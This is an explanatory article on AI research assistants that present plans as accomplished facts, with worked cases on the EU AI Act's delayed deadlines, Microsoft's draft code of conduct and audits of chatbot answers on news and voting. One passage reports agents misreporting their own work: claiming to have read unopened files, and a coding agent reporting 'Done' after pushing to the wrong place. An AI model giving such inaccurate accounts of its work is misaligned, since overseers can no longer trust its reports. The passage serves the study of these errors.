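# AI research assistants that report plans and announcements as accomplished facts

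## What the error is and where it can enter a report

A research assistant built on a language model takes a question, searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes a report with citations. Such reports sometimes present a plan as something that has already happened. In an invented example, a health ministry announces, "The ministry will open 40 clinics by 2027," and the assistant writes, "The ministry has opened 40 clinics." The ministry, the number and the link to the source are correct, but the verb is wrong, and a patient who sets out for one of the clinics may find that it hasn't been built.

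Status means how far an item has progressed by a given date. The faulty summary overstates status because it describes the clinics as further along than the evidence shows. Reports also understate status, for example when a report written in autumn says the clinics are "due to open" although they opened in spring. Any test of an assistant has to count both errors, or an assistant that hedges everything will score well.

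### From proposal to achieved aim

A plan passes through several stages on its way to a result. The table follows the invented clinics and an equally invented nuclear reactor.

| Stage | Policy: the clinics | Technology: the reactor | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | A party paper suggests 40 rural clinics | Engineers pitch a design to a utility | The paper or the pitch |
| Announced or pledged | The minister promises to open them by 2027 | The utility names a site and a start year | A dated statement from whoever has to act |
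| Adopted | Parliament votes the money | The utility's board approves the investment | The vote or the board's decision |
| Scheduled | Contracts fix an opening date for each clinic | The grid operator sets a connection date | A timetable that still holds on the day of the question |
| Piloted | Two clinics take patients on trial | A test unit runs at low power | Records of the trial, including its size |
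| In force or operating | All 40 clinics take patients | The reactor sells electricity | Opening records, a commissioning certificate |
| Achieved its aim | Rural patients wait less than they would have without the clinics | The reactor supplies power at the promised cost | A measurement of the aim itself |

The order is not fixed. A pilot often comes before adoption, and a small project may skip half the stages in the table. Projects also stall or get cancelled, so people who track them professionally need more labels than these. Global Energy Monitor, which keeps databases of power plants, lists a nuclear unit as "announced" when it appears in corporate or government plans but nobody has taken a concrete step such as applying for a permit. The unit moves to "pre-construction" when its backers actively seek approvals, land or financing, and to "operating" only after formal commissioning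 and the start of commercial operation. If the researchers see no progress for two years, they infer that the owner has shelved the unit, and after four years that the owner has cancelled it. This is much safer than assuming that a target date was met because it has passed.

The European Parliament's *Legislative Train*, a public tracker of EU legislation, labels files as announced, tabled, blocked, close to adoption, adopted/completed or withdrawn. The Parliament's *About the Legislative Train* explains that the tracker is updated monthly and that users can see where a file stood in earlier months. A status is therefore incomplete without a date. The label "adopted/completed" describes the lawmakers' part of the work, but a law can pass long before anyone has to obey it, and a reader in a hurry could take "completed" to mean "in force".

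Each step up the table is a new claim, and evidence for one stage does not establish the next. For example, *Nearly 60 countries have 'dramatically' cut plans to build coal plants* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that, of the coal plants in planning or under construction in 2015, developers cancelled 55% and completed a third, while the rest are still in development. Someone who had changed every "will build" of 2015 into "has built" would have been wrong about two plants in three, even though some of those plants were already under construction.

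Totals for data-centre capacity can mislead when they combine projects at different stages. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports, using figures from the data firm Sightline Climate, that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 was still at the announced stage with no sign of construction, while five gigawatts were under construction. A report that described both as "being built" would give more than three times the true figure. Reports of cancellations need the same care. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industry, disputed the claim that half of the US data centres due in 2026 had been cancelled or delayed, arguing that almost all the projects in question were early-stage announcements that were never likely to meet a 2026 date. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) estimates that $64 billion of investment was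 halted in the third quarter of 2026, and this was also planned investment. A summary that said developers had abandoned $64 billion worth of finished buildings would overstate how far the projects had got.

The top step, from launching a programme to meeting its aim, is easy to miss even for a careful writer. A ministry can open all 40 clinics without reducing waiting times, perhaps because it could not find doctors to staff them. Fact-checkers who follow political promises have a rule for part of this problem. Jacobson (2025), in *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump's promises*, explains that the site rates promises on "measurable outcomes, not intentions or efforts", so a president who tries but fails to enact a policy does not earn a "Promise Kept". In August 2026 the scorecard on PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* had 15 of 75 promises as kept, 32 as in the works and 22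 as stalled. But even a kept promise can fail to achieve its purpose. A president who promises a tariff can keep the promise by imposing it, even if the factories it was meant to bring back do not return.

### What the wording claims, and whether it still holds

Linguists distinguish the event in a sentence from its modality, the wording that marks the event as possible, intended, required or predicted. *A Modality Lexicon and its use in Automatic Tagging* (2014) uses the example "John may go to NY", where the basic proposition is John's going and "may" supplies the modality. In the ministry's announcement, the event is the opening of 40 clinics and "will" marks it as still to come. A separate concept, event factuality, is whether the text presents the event as having happened, not having happened, or uncertain.

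Modal words are not a reliable guide to whether an event happened, as *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (2021) shows. "She was able to reach the shore" contains an expression of ability, yet the reader learns that she got there. A sentence with no "may" or "will" can also mislead. *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (2018) gives the example "A passerby called the police to report the body." Most readers would assume that the police heard about the body, until they read in the next sentence that the line was busy. Similarly, "The ministry signed contracts to open 40 clinics" presents the signing as a fact but the opening only as its purpose. The 2018 paper points out that judging whether an event happened often takes the entire document or knowledge from outside it, which makes the judgment difficult for a program that has read only three lines of a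 search result.

The error is simple enough to produce deliberately. *InFi-Check* (2026), a fact-checking project, includes an instruction for a model to find a prediction and rewrite it as a statement about an event that has already occurred.

A claim in a report is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not the claim is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes output that conflicts with the supplied text from output that conflicts with the world. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar distinction to define two tests. A claim fails the faithfulness test if the reference text does not support it, but fails the factual test only if it contradicts the reference or is untrue. A true detail that the reference omits therefore fails the first test and passes the second. Suppose an assistant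 wrote "has opened 40 clinics" from the announcement alone, and the ministry had in fact finished early and opened all 40. The claim would be true by luck, but still unfaithful.

The opposite case, a sentence that is faithful to its source but false, is more troublesome for anyone who checks reports against their citations. Suppose the announcement dates from March 2025 and a user asks about it in December 2026. The assistant writes that the ministry "will open 40 clinics by 2027", as announced. By then the ministry may have opened the clinics early, in which case the sentence understates their status. The finance ministry may have pushed the date back to 2029, or a new minister may have dropped the plan. The sentence matches its source in all these cases, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem. The comparison doesn't test currency, which is whether a source's content still holds on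 the date of the question. The span of dates during which a statement or rule applies is its validity period.

England's hospital-building programme is a real case similar to the invented clinics. In October 2020 the government announced an expanded programme, with a target of 40 new hospitals by 2030. By 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, expected 32 of them by that date, according to its *Progress with the New Hospital Programme*. The government then reset the timetable. The National Audit Office's *Update on the New Hospital Programme* (2026) counts 46 schemes, of which five were already complete when the government committed funding to the other 41 in January 2025. Some of the most urgent schemes, which replace hospitals with unsound lightweight concrete, have been delayed past their 2030 deadline to 2032–33, according to the National Audit Office's *New Hospital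 Programme on firmer footing*. A report written today from the 2020 announcement could repeat it accurately and still be wrong about both the number and the date. A report that omitted the words "committed funding to" could present all 46 schemes as finished instead of five.

An AI assistant can repeat its source faithfully and still state a falsehood. In an example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, Microsoft's Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and the alliance had 32 members. The toolkit classifies this as out-of-date information. Its category for chronology errors covers the status error in both directions, treating past events as still to come and claiming that future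 events have already happened.

### The steps of a research agent

Research agents carry out this work over many steps. They differ in detail but share a general design. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into planning, developing search questions, exploring the web and generating the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how several open-source systems divide the work among components. A search engine finds pages, a "searcher" compresses them into summaries and excerpts, a "researcher" writes notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The paper compares passing information along this chain to a game of telephone. The fact that the clinics are only planned can be lost at any of these steps.

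The error can start with the query. A user asks what the ministry has done for rural health, and the agent searches for "clinics opened by ministry". The search returns the announcement because it shares most of those words. In MS-Agent, one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examine, the orchestrator writes its plan before any web search, so the plan could include a heading such as "New clinics opened" before the system has found any evidence for it.

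The agent usually sees a search excerpt first, with a title and a few lines of text. Headlines drop verbs, so "40 new clinics for rural towns" could describe clinics that are promised or clinics that have opened. An excerpt may also omit a condition by beginning just after the words "subject to funding". Some search services write one answer from several results, and can blend the announcement with a story about a different clinic that did open.

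Reading the full page would often settle whether something has happened or is only planned. But MS-Agent's page summariser takes in at most 50,000 characters, so it may miss a timetable in the annex of a long government document. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator can retrieve a list of the titles and addresses of pages found during the run. Hirsch and colleagues built their method to detect citations based only on such a title. The publication date can also be lost at this stage, and without it nobody can tell whether "next year" means 2026 or 2027.

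The verb is most likely to be lost in the notes. "Ministry, 40 clinics, 2027" is a reasonable note for a person who remembers the page, but the orchestrator may never have seen the page and has to supply a verb when it writes the draft. Under a heading about achievements, it could easily choose "opened". A slightly longer note, "announced March 2025, to open by 2027", would make clear that the clinics were only planned. Rewriting can also make a claim sound more or less certain than the original did, a change known as certainty distortion.

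By the final report, the mistake may have become a table column or a line in the executive summary. A review step may not catch it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) observes that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they check the report's internal consistency instead of finding earlier errors. A reviewer that has only the note "40 clinics, 2027" has no basis for flagging the mistake. Early errors also affect later research. Once the notes list the clinics as open, the assistant may next search for how many patients they treat.

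### Fabrication and false reports of finished work

A fabricated claim has no source. In one case from the BBC and EBU toolkit, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists. The status error is harder to catch because the clinics announcement does exist. Someone who checks only whether the link works and the page is on topic will reject the invented article but accept the claim about the clinics. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) similarly point out that a real and relevant source can fail to justify the claim attached to it in a legal answer. They require, among other things, that the source support the claim and be current on the date of the analysis, and they count reliance on a rule that is "not yet effective" as a separate failure.

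An agent can also misreport its own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, say that an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts, such as having read a file it never opened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, and the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Here too the agent reports something unfinished as finished, but different evidence exposes the error. "Done" can be checked against what the agent did, whereas checking "has opened 40 clinics" requires looking at the ministry's announcement and then at what has happened to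 the clinics since. An agent could make both errors in one sentence by writing that it had confirmed the openings on the ministry's website when it never visited the site and the clinics are still under construction.

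## Two worked cases: an EU deadline that moved and a company code not yet in use

The invented clinics involve few documents. A real plan produces proposals, votes, press releases and amendments, and an assistant has to work out which of them counts on the day of the question. Two cases from 2026 test this well. One is the European Union's delay of part of its AI Act, where official documents give dates for nearly every step. The other is a draft code of conduct from Microsoft, where the company's own statements are almost the only evidence. The assistant's sentences below are hypothetical, and the published mistakes come from law firms, news sites and the EU's own press offices.

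### How the deadline moved

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages. Some of the heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, whose providers must prepare detailed technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices. The law firm Cooley gives the original deadlines as 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for the Annex I products.

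By late 2025 the technical standards that companies needed were behind schedule, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a delay. Such a proposal changes no one's duties until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopt the same text.

Parliament and the Council each first had to settle a negotiating position. Parliament did so on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45. The headline of its press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), includes "delayed application", although the text explains that the proposal "would delay" the duties. Anyone who saw only the headline would have put the delay four months too early. Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update* similarly treated the Council's position as final, writing that under this mandate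 the rules "will now take effect" on the later dates. A fact-checker would pass that sentence today because those dates turned out to be right, but at the time the Council could not have moved the deadline alone.

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Both institutions still had to adopt it and intended to do so before 2 August, according to Parliament's announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted as *AI Act*.

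Parliament voted on 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, its release on the vote, gives the new deadlines near the top, as dates from which the duties "will apply". It mentions near the end that the Council must still adopt the law, so an agent that keeps only the opening paragraphs would lose that condition. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) likewise describes Parliament as "delaying" the rules. The law firm Morais Leitão was more careful, explaining that the changes would bind nobody until the Council had adopted them and the EU's Official Journal had published them.

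The Council adopted the law on 29 June, as the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms. The two presidents signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

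The regulation is enough to check every step from the June votes onwards, because a footnote dates both votes. Sources give different dates for the earlier steps. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Council's June press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, lists the Commission's proposal under 17 November and the announcement of the deal under 6 May. Parliament's release has 19 November for the proposal, and Agence Europe has 7 May for the deal.

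Even the regulation itself can mislead. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the high-risk duties in general. The recital mentions only two sentences later that the Act had set different dates for the two groups. An assistant that relied on the first sentence could wrongly tell a toy maker that it had gained two years rather than one.

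### Four sentences at five dates

The table applies only to the listed uses. A sentence counts as true if it matched the law in force, or the state of the negotiations, on the date at the top of the column.

| Sentence | 20 Nov 2025 | 8 May 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 5 Dec 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The duties apply." | False | False | False | False | False |
| "Under current law, the duties start on 2 August 2026." | True | True | True | False | False |
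| "Negotiators have agreed to delay the duties." | False | True | True | True | True |
| "The EU has delayed the duties." | False | False | False | True | True |

"The duties apply" is false in every column, but an assistant can easily make this mistake in December 2026. If it compares the 2024 timetable with the current date, it can conclude that the duties began four months ago. The sentence will become true on 2 December 2027 if the EU doesn't change the date again, though most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

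The 30 June column is the hardest to mark. Parliament and the Council had both voted, so a newspaper could reasonably have written that the EU had delayed the duties. A company's lawyer would have objected that the law in force still contained the August date, and that if publication had slipped by a week, that date would have arrived before the delay took effect. A test that uses 30 June should state which reading counts as correct, or give full marks to an answer such as "Parliament and the Council have adopted a delay, but it is not yet in force."

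True-or-false marking also misses a mistake in the third row. On 5 December it is still true that negotiators have agreed to delay the duties, but saying only this would lead a reader to assume that the delay was still pending. An assistant could make the same mistake by copying the Council's June release, which describes what the new dates "would be". So the marker has to check both whether the answer is true and whether it gives the latest stage reached.

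The phrase "in force" is also ambiguous. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, avoids it for EU laws because entry into force often only begins a transition period, and regulators can enforce a duty only once it is "applicable". The AI Act has been in force since 2024, so an EU lawyer could defend the sentence "the Act's high-risk rules are in force", but an employer who uses AI to screen job applicants would take it to mean that the company must already comply. In its release, the Council uses the phrase in the employer's sense, writing that the high-risk provisions had been due to "enter into force" in August 2026. An assistant can avoid the ambiguity by writing "apply from" and giving the date.

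### What did start on 2 August 2026

Shortening the last sentence in the table to "The EU has delayed the AI Act" would be misleading on any date, because parts of the Act were not delayed. Its transparency duties started on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and organisations that publish deepfakes have to disclose them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that the amending regulation generally left this date alone. The regulation also did not suspend the duties that already applied, such as those for general-purpose models. According to Cooley, the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office stayed on the August schedule too.

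The regulation did give some providers more time to meet one transparency duty, marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The regulation also added a new ban, which a summary that mentions only postponement would miss. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with some conditions on when a provider is liable. An assistant answering on 5 December that copied "until 2 December" from a page written in the summer would understate the ban's status, because the ban would already be in force.

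Parliament's June release quotes Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, as saying "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". According to the same release, further down, most of the Act's provisions will start to apply on 2 August 2026. An assistant could quote Kokalari accurately, link to an official page and still leave a chatbot company believing that it had nothing to do that summer.

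### Mistakes an assistant could inherit

The Council's release describes the extra time for marking content as three months, but the same sentence gives the deadline as 2 December, four months after 2 August. Four months is also the figure in the regulation. A newsletter item from the consultancy iason also gives "three months" and links to the Council's announcement of the May deal, which is probably where it got the number. An assistant looking for a second source would find the newsletter and become more confident in the three-month figure, although the figure on both pages probably came from the same press office.

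Data Protection Report makes a more serious mistake. Its main text gives the correct new dates for the high-risk duties, 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. But a timeline on the same page gives 2 December 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2026 for Annex I, which are one and two years too early. The timeline also describes Annex III systems as "embedded in a product", which is a description of Annex I systems. Elsewhere, the blog says that systems on the market before 2 December 2026 get extra time to comply with the content-marking rules, but the regulation's cut-off is 2 August 2026. These look like ordinary typing errors, and a lawyer who read the whole page would probably notice that the years clash.

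An agent might not read the whole page. Suppose a recruitment company asks on 5 December 2026 whether it has to comply with the high-risk duties. The agent searches for the application date and finds the blog. The timeline is the easiest part to extract because each entry is a date followed by a short statement, so the agent's notes might contain only "2 December 2026: Annex III high-risk obligations apply." The agent then compares that date with today's and writes that the duties have applied for three days. The citation leads to a real law firm's page that contains that line, so a checker that sees only the cited passage will accept the answer. A checker that sees the full page might notice the contradiction, but it would still need the regulation to decide which year is right.

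The amended dates are in point 40 of the regulation's first article, far enough into the document that a page summariser with a length limit could miss them. An agent looking for a date of application could search the text for that phrase instead of reading from the top.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for the models it builds itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the draft "would require" these models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand. Microsoft sought six weeks of public feedback. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that after this the code was "going to be used to train the models that we build". Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI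 models as safety concerns mount*, adds that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

In September, the code was a proposal accompanied by a pledge. Microsoft called it a consultation in the title of its announcement, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), which continues "A public consultation on our Code of Conduct for MAI Models". But writers can easily drop the word "draft". Revell's headline leaves it out, although the title in the browser tab keeps it. A day after publication, Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, wrote that the code "binds its own models, not the ones it hosts". This was a fair point about which models the code covers, but "binds" was premature. The Reuters story also compares the draft with the constitution that Anthropic wrote years earlier for its Claude models. An assistant that turned this comparison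 into a table of company rules could easily list both documents as if they were in use.

The following table sets out what an assistant could write about the code on 5 December 2026.

| Sentence | Acceptable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct for its own models." | Yes | It did so on 14 September |
| "The draft would forbid models to resist shutdown." | Yes | "Would" keeps the rule conditional |
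| "In September, Microsoft said it would train models on the code after a consultation." | Yes | The sentence dates the plan and says whose it is |
| "Microsoft is consulting the public on the code." | Only with newer evidence | Six weeks from 14 September ended on 26 October |
| "Microsoft trains its models on the code." | No | Suleyman described this as a later step |
| "The code covers every model that Microsoft hosts." | No | The draft is for in-house models |
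| "Microsoft's models accept shutdown." | No | A draft rule is not evidence of behaviour |
| "Microsoft has no rules for its models." | No | It may have others besides this code |

An assistant can't conclude that training on the code has begun just because the six-week consultation has ended. Suleyman said that training would come "after that", but Microsoft may still be revising the text. A news search found no report of a revised version, but this is only weak evidence because a company can change its training without announcing it. The third sentence in the table is the safest way to describe the plan because it stays true whatever Microsoft has done since. A user who wants to know the present position also needs to hear that the statement is from September.

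An assistant could make another false claim because of the menu on Microsoft AI's page for its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The menu advertises models that the company has already released, including MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Voice-2. If a program strips the page down to plain text, the names of the code and the models would appear close together, and an assistant could combine them into "MAI-Thinking-1 follows the Humanist AI Code of Conduct". That would be false because Microsoft released the model before the planned training on the code could begin.

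Hedging every sentence about the draft would also be a mistake. Microsoft asserts in the draft that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood for AI. It took those positions when it published them, even if it later edits the wording, so "Microsoft may come to reject legal personhood for AI" would be an understatement. The rule on shutdown is different because it concerns how future models should behave. An assistant could report that rule as in use only if Microsoft stated that it had trained a particular model on the code. Reporting that the model accepts shutdown would require results from tests in which someone tried to shut it down.

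## What audits of AI assistants found on news and public policy

Several organisations have asked AI assistants questions about news, elections and public policy and graded the answers. They found many timing errors, but in most of the cases they describe, the assistant was behind events, giving an old rule as current or treating a past event as still to come. The clearest evidence of AI overstating progress comes from a smaller source. A researcher who used AI tools to survey health programmes found that the tools had labelled about a dozen pilots as programmes that were scaling up.

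### The broadcasters' study

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Some also asked about local news, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The main results come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

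Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant issue, one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four assistants. The journalists gave a separate accuracy rating only for direct quotations, so the 20% figure does not separate out-of-date answers from invented ones.

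The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common issues. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The claim about the trial's status was almost 20 years old, but someone who checked it only against the cited article would have found it supported.

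The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, the study's companion guide, has a category for chronology errors that includes both future events reported as past and past events reported as still to come. Its only example of the first is an invented answer that treats the 2028 US election as over. Both real answers in the category make the second mistake. In June 2025 the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne received a Copilot answer that two NASA astronauts were "expected to return to Earth in February", when they were already back. Radio France asked Gemini whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, and the answer treated his re-election as hypothetical, months after he had won. Gemini had cited a White House page with the correct information, so outdated documents, which a later section covers, cannot explain every error of this kind.

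These two examples show that assistants understate status, but not that they do so more often than they overstate it, because the toolkit gives only one or two illustrative examples of each failure. Most of the shared questions that the EBU quotes concern past events or present facts, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake or why the astronauts were stuck in space. Such questions give an assistant little opportunity to report a plan as accomplished.

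The question that comes closest to testing whether assistants report plans as accomplished facts is "Is Türkiye in the EU?", because Türkiye has applied to join but is not a member. Leaving sourcing aside, 18% of the answers had a significant issue, one of the lowest rates in the study, but that figure doesn't show how many, if any, called Türkiye a member. The lowest rate, 9%, was for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, which was then a year away. So a future event need not be difficult if the plan is stable and well known. The assistants did much worse on stories that kept changing, with significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the Myanmar death toll. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that assistants often combined articles published at different times into one account. With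 a building programme, an assistant could take the word "opened" from a recent story and apply it to the larger number in an old announcement.

Two of the legal errors in the study resemble overstated status, but neither is clearly a case of it. The BBC found that Gemini said it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the coming law would ban their sale and supply. Gemini had the timing right but wrongly applied the ban to customers instead of shops. Perplexity told Czech Radio that surrogacy "is prohibited by law" in Czechia, where the law neither prohibits nor permits it. That answer describes a nonexistent ban as in force, but nothing in the EBU's account suggests that Perplexity had mistaken a proposed ban for law.

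The percentages also come from older models. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and their makers have since replaced both. Assistants had already improved between the BBC's first test in December 2024 and this one. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The graders also worked for news organisations that want more control over how assistants use their content. That hardly matters for clear errors, such as naming a dead Pope as the current one, but it could affect where a journalist draws the line between "some" and "significant" issues.

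### Policies and voting rules that had changed

Public policy is a harder test than most news because an old rule can stay online for years beside the new one. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is running a benchmark in 2026, and its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks in which the charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day. Staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support, for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

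Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave an outdated policy or statistic as if it were current. Full Fact warns that such errors can have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements. Several models also presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

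Asking the same question every day is a good way to look for errors of status. If a new rule on asylum support starts on 1 October, an answer that describes it as in force is false on 30 September and true the next day. A benchmark that asks on both days can catch assistants that report the change too early or too late. The scoring would need care, though, because Full Fact's consistency criterion rewards materially the same answer over time, and here the answer should change on 1 October.

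In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six models on voting information in the United States (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). It used 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Unlike the broadcasters, it scored outdated answers separately from other inaccurate ones. In English, 6% of the answers were outdated, 6% were inaccurate in other ways and 16% were incomplete or unclear. In Spanish, outdated and inaccurate answers together made up 18%.

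One of the worst results was on an Arizona question about mail ballots. If officials cannot match the signature on a ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. The permanent law allowed five business days after an election that included a federal office, but a temporary law cut this to five calendar days for the 2024–2026 elections. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the longer period. For the election on 3 November 2026, the shorter period ends on 8 November and the longer one on 10 November, so a voter who trusted the answer could have been two days late. Because the change is temporary, the longer period may apply again at a later election.

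For Pennsylvania, every model warned, in at least one of the two languages, that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the envelope was misdated or undated, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. For Minnesota, models often said that an absentee ballot witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024. In both states, the models missed a change that had already happened, rather than reporting a pending bill as law.

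A result from Utah may matter more for research reports. Voters there must write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained what happens without them. The numbers are small, but the status of a programme is usually a passing detail in a research report, as the four-digit rule was in the broader questions. An assistant that correctly says a ministry has not yet opened 40 planned clinics, when asked directly, might still write "the 40 new clinics" in a report on rural health.

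A later study, by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, found a similar level of error. It tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's 2 November 2026 story on the study, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

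Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. OpenAI said that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. OpenAI seems to have been responding to a separate test, in which NPR's reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, and its statement doesn't address the 13.9% figure. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

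States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports much better results. The organisation found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in the 402 responses it collected in January and February 2026. Part of the improvement may have come from Google, which began replacing its written summaries for election questions with bare lists of links during the second round. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contained no sentences to check for errors.

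The questions differed too. States United asked what voters routinely ask, such as how to register and when the primary is, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues chose states for their recent or pending rule changes. Both studies included Arizona and Pennsylvania, so an assistant may well handle the common questions about a state and still miss an amended deadline. The answers to common questions can also change. In early 2026, around the time of the second round, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July. In June, Meta's Muse Spark still gave the August date.

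### Health programmes that were "scaling nationally"

The larger audits don't isolate the error of reporting plans as accomplished facts, but Nate Miller, who used AI tools to research community health programmes, describes it in a newsletter. Miller divides the tools' mistakes into six types: fabrication, miscounting, misclassification, faulty citations, marketing copy taken as evidence, and inference stated as fact. Overstated status falls under misclassification. The tools had labelled many programmes "Active scaling" because their documents used phrases such as "scaling nationally", which often meant that the organisation planned to expand or had received money to do so. After comparing the labels with where the programmes operated, Miller moved about 12 of them from "scaling" to "pilot".

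Miller's research covered 37 programmes. If all 12 were among them, the tools had overstated the status of about a third, well above the overall share of outdated or inaccurate answers in any of the voting studies. But this is one person's account of one project, in a field where organisations have a strong incentive to sound successful to donors. It shows that the error happens in real research and can affect many items at once, though it can't be used to estimate how often the error happens elsewhere.

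These errors come partly from the source documents. "Scaling nationally" is in the present tense, so a tool that copies it is reproducing its source accurately. Miller mentions a programme that claimed to be transforming healthcare nationwide while operating in 21 facilities in one region. Official lists can be just as unreliable. Bot Mutiny also summarises a Guardian report about 29 NHS trusts that a list showed as already benefiting from a data platform built by Palantir. The trusts said that the platform was not live or that they did not use it. NHS England says that nearly 140 trusts report benefits. An assistant that relied on the list could overstate the rollout even if it read the list correctly.

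Another of Miller's six types involves a smaller shift. A source said that researchers would test whether an AI model's answers were accurate and culturally appropriate. The AI-written report described producing such answers as the programme's goal, which left out that accuracy was an open question. This is not yet overstated status, because the report did not claim that the programme had succeeded, but a second rewrite could easily turn the goal into an achievement.

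### Why there is still no rate for overstated status

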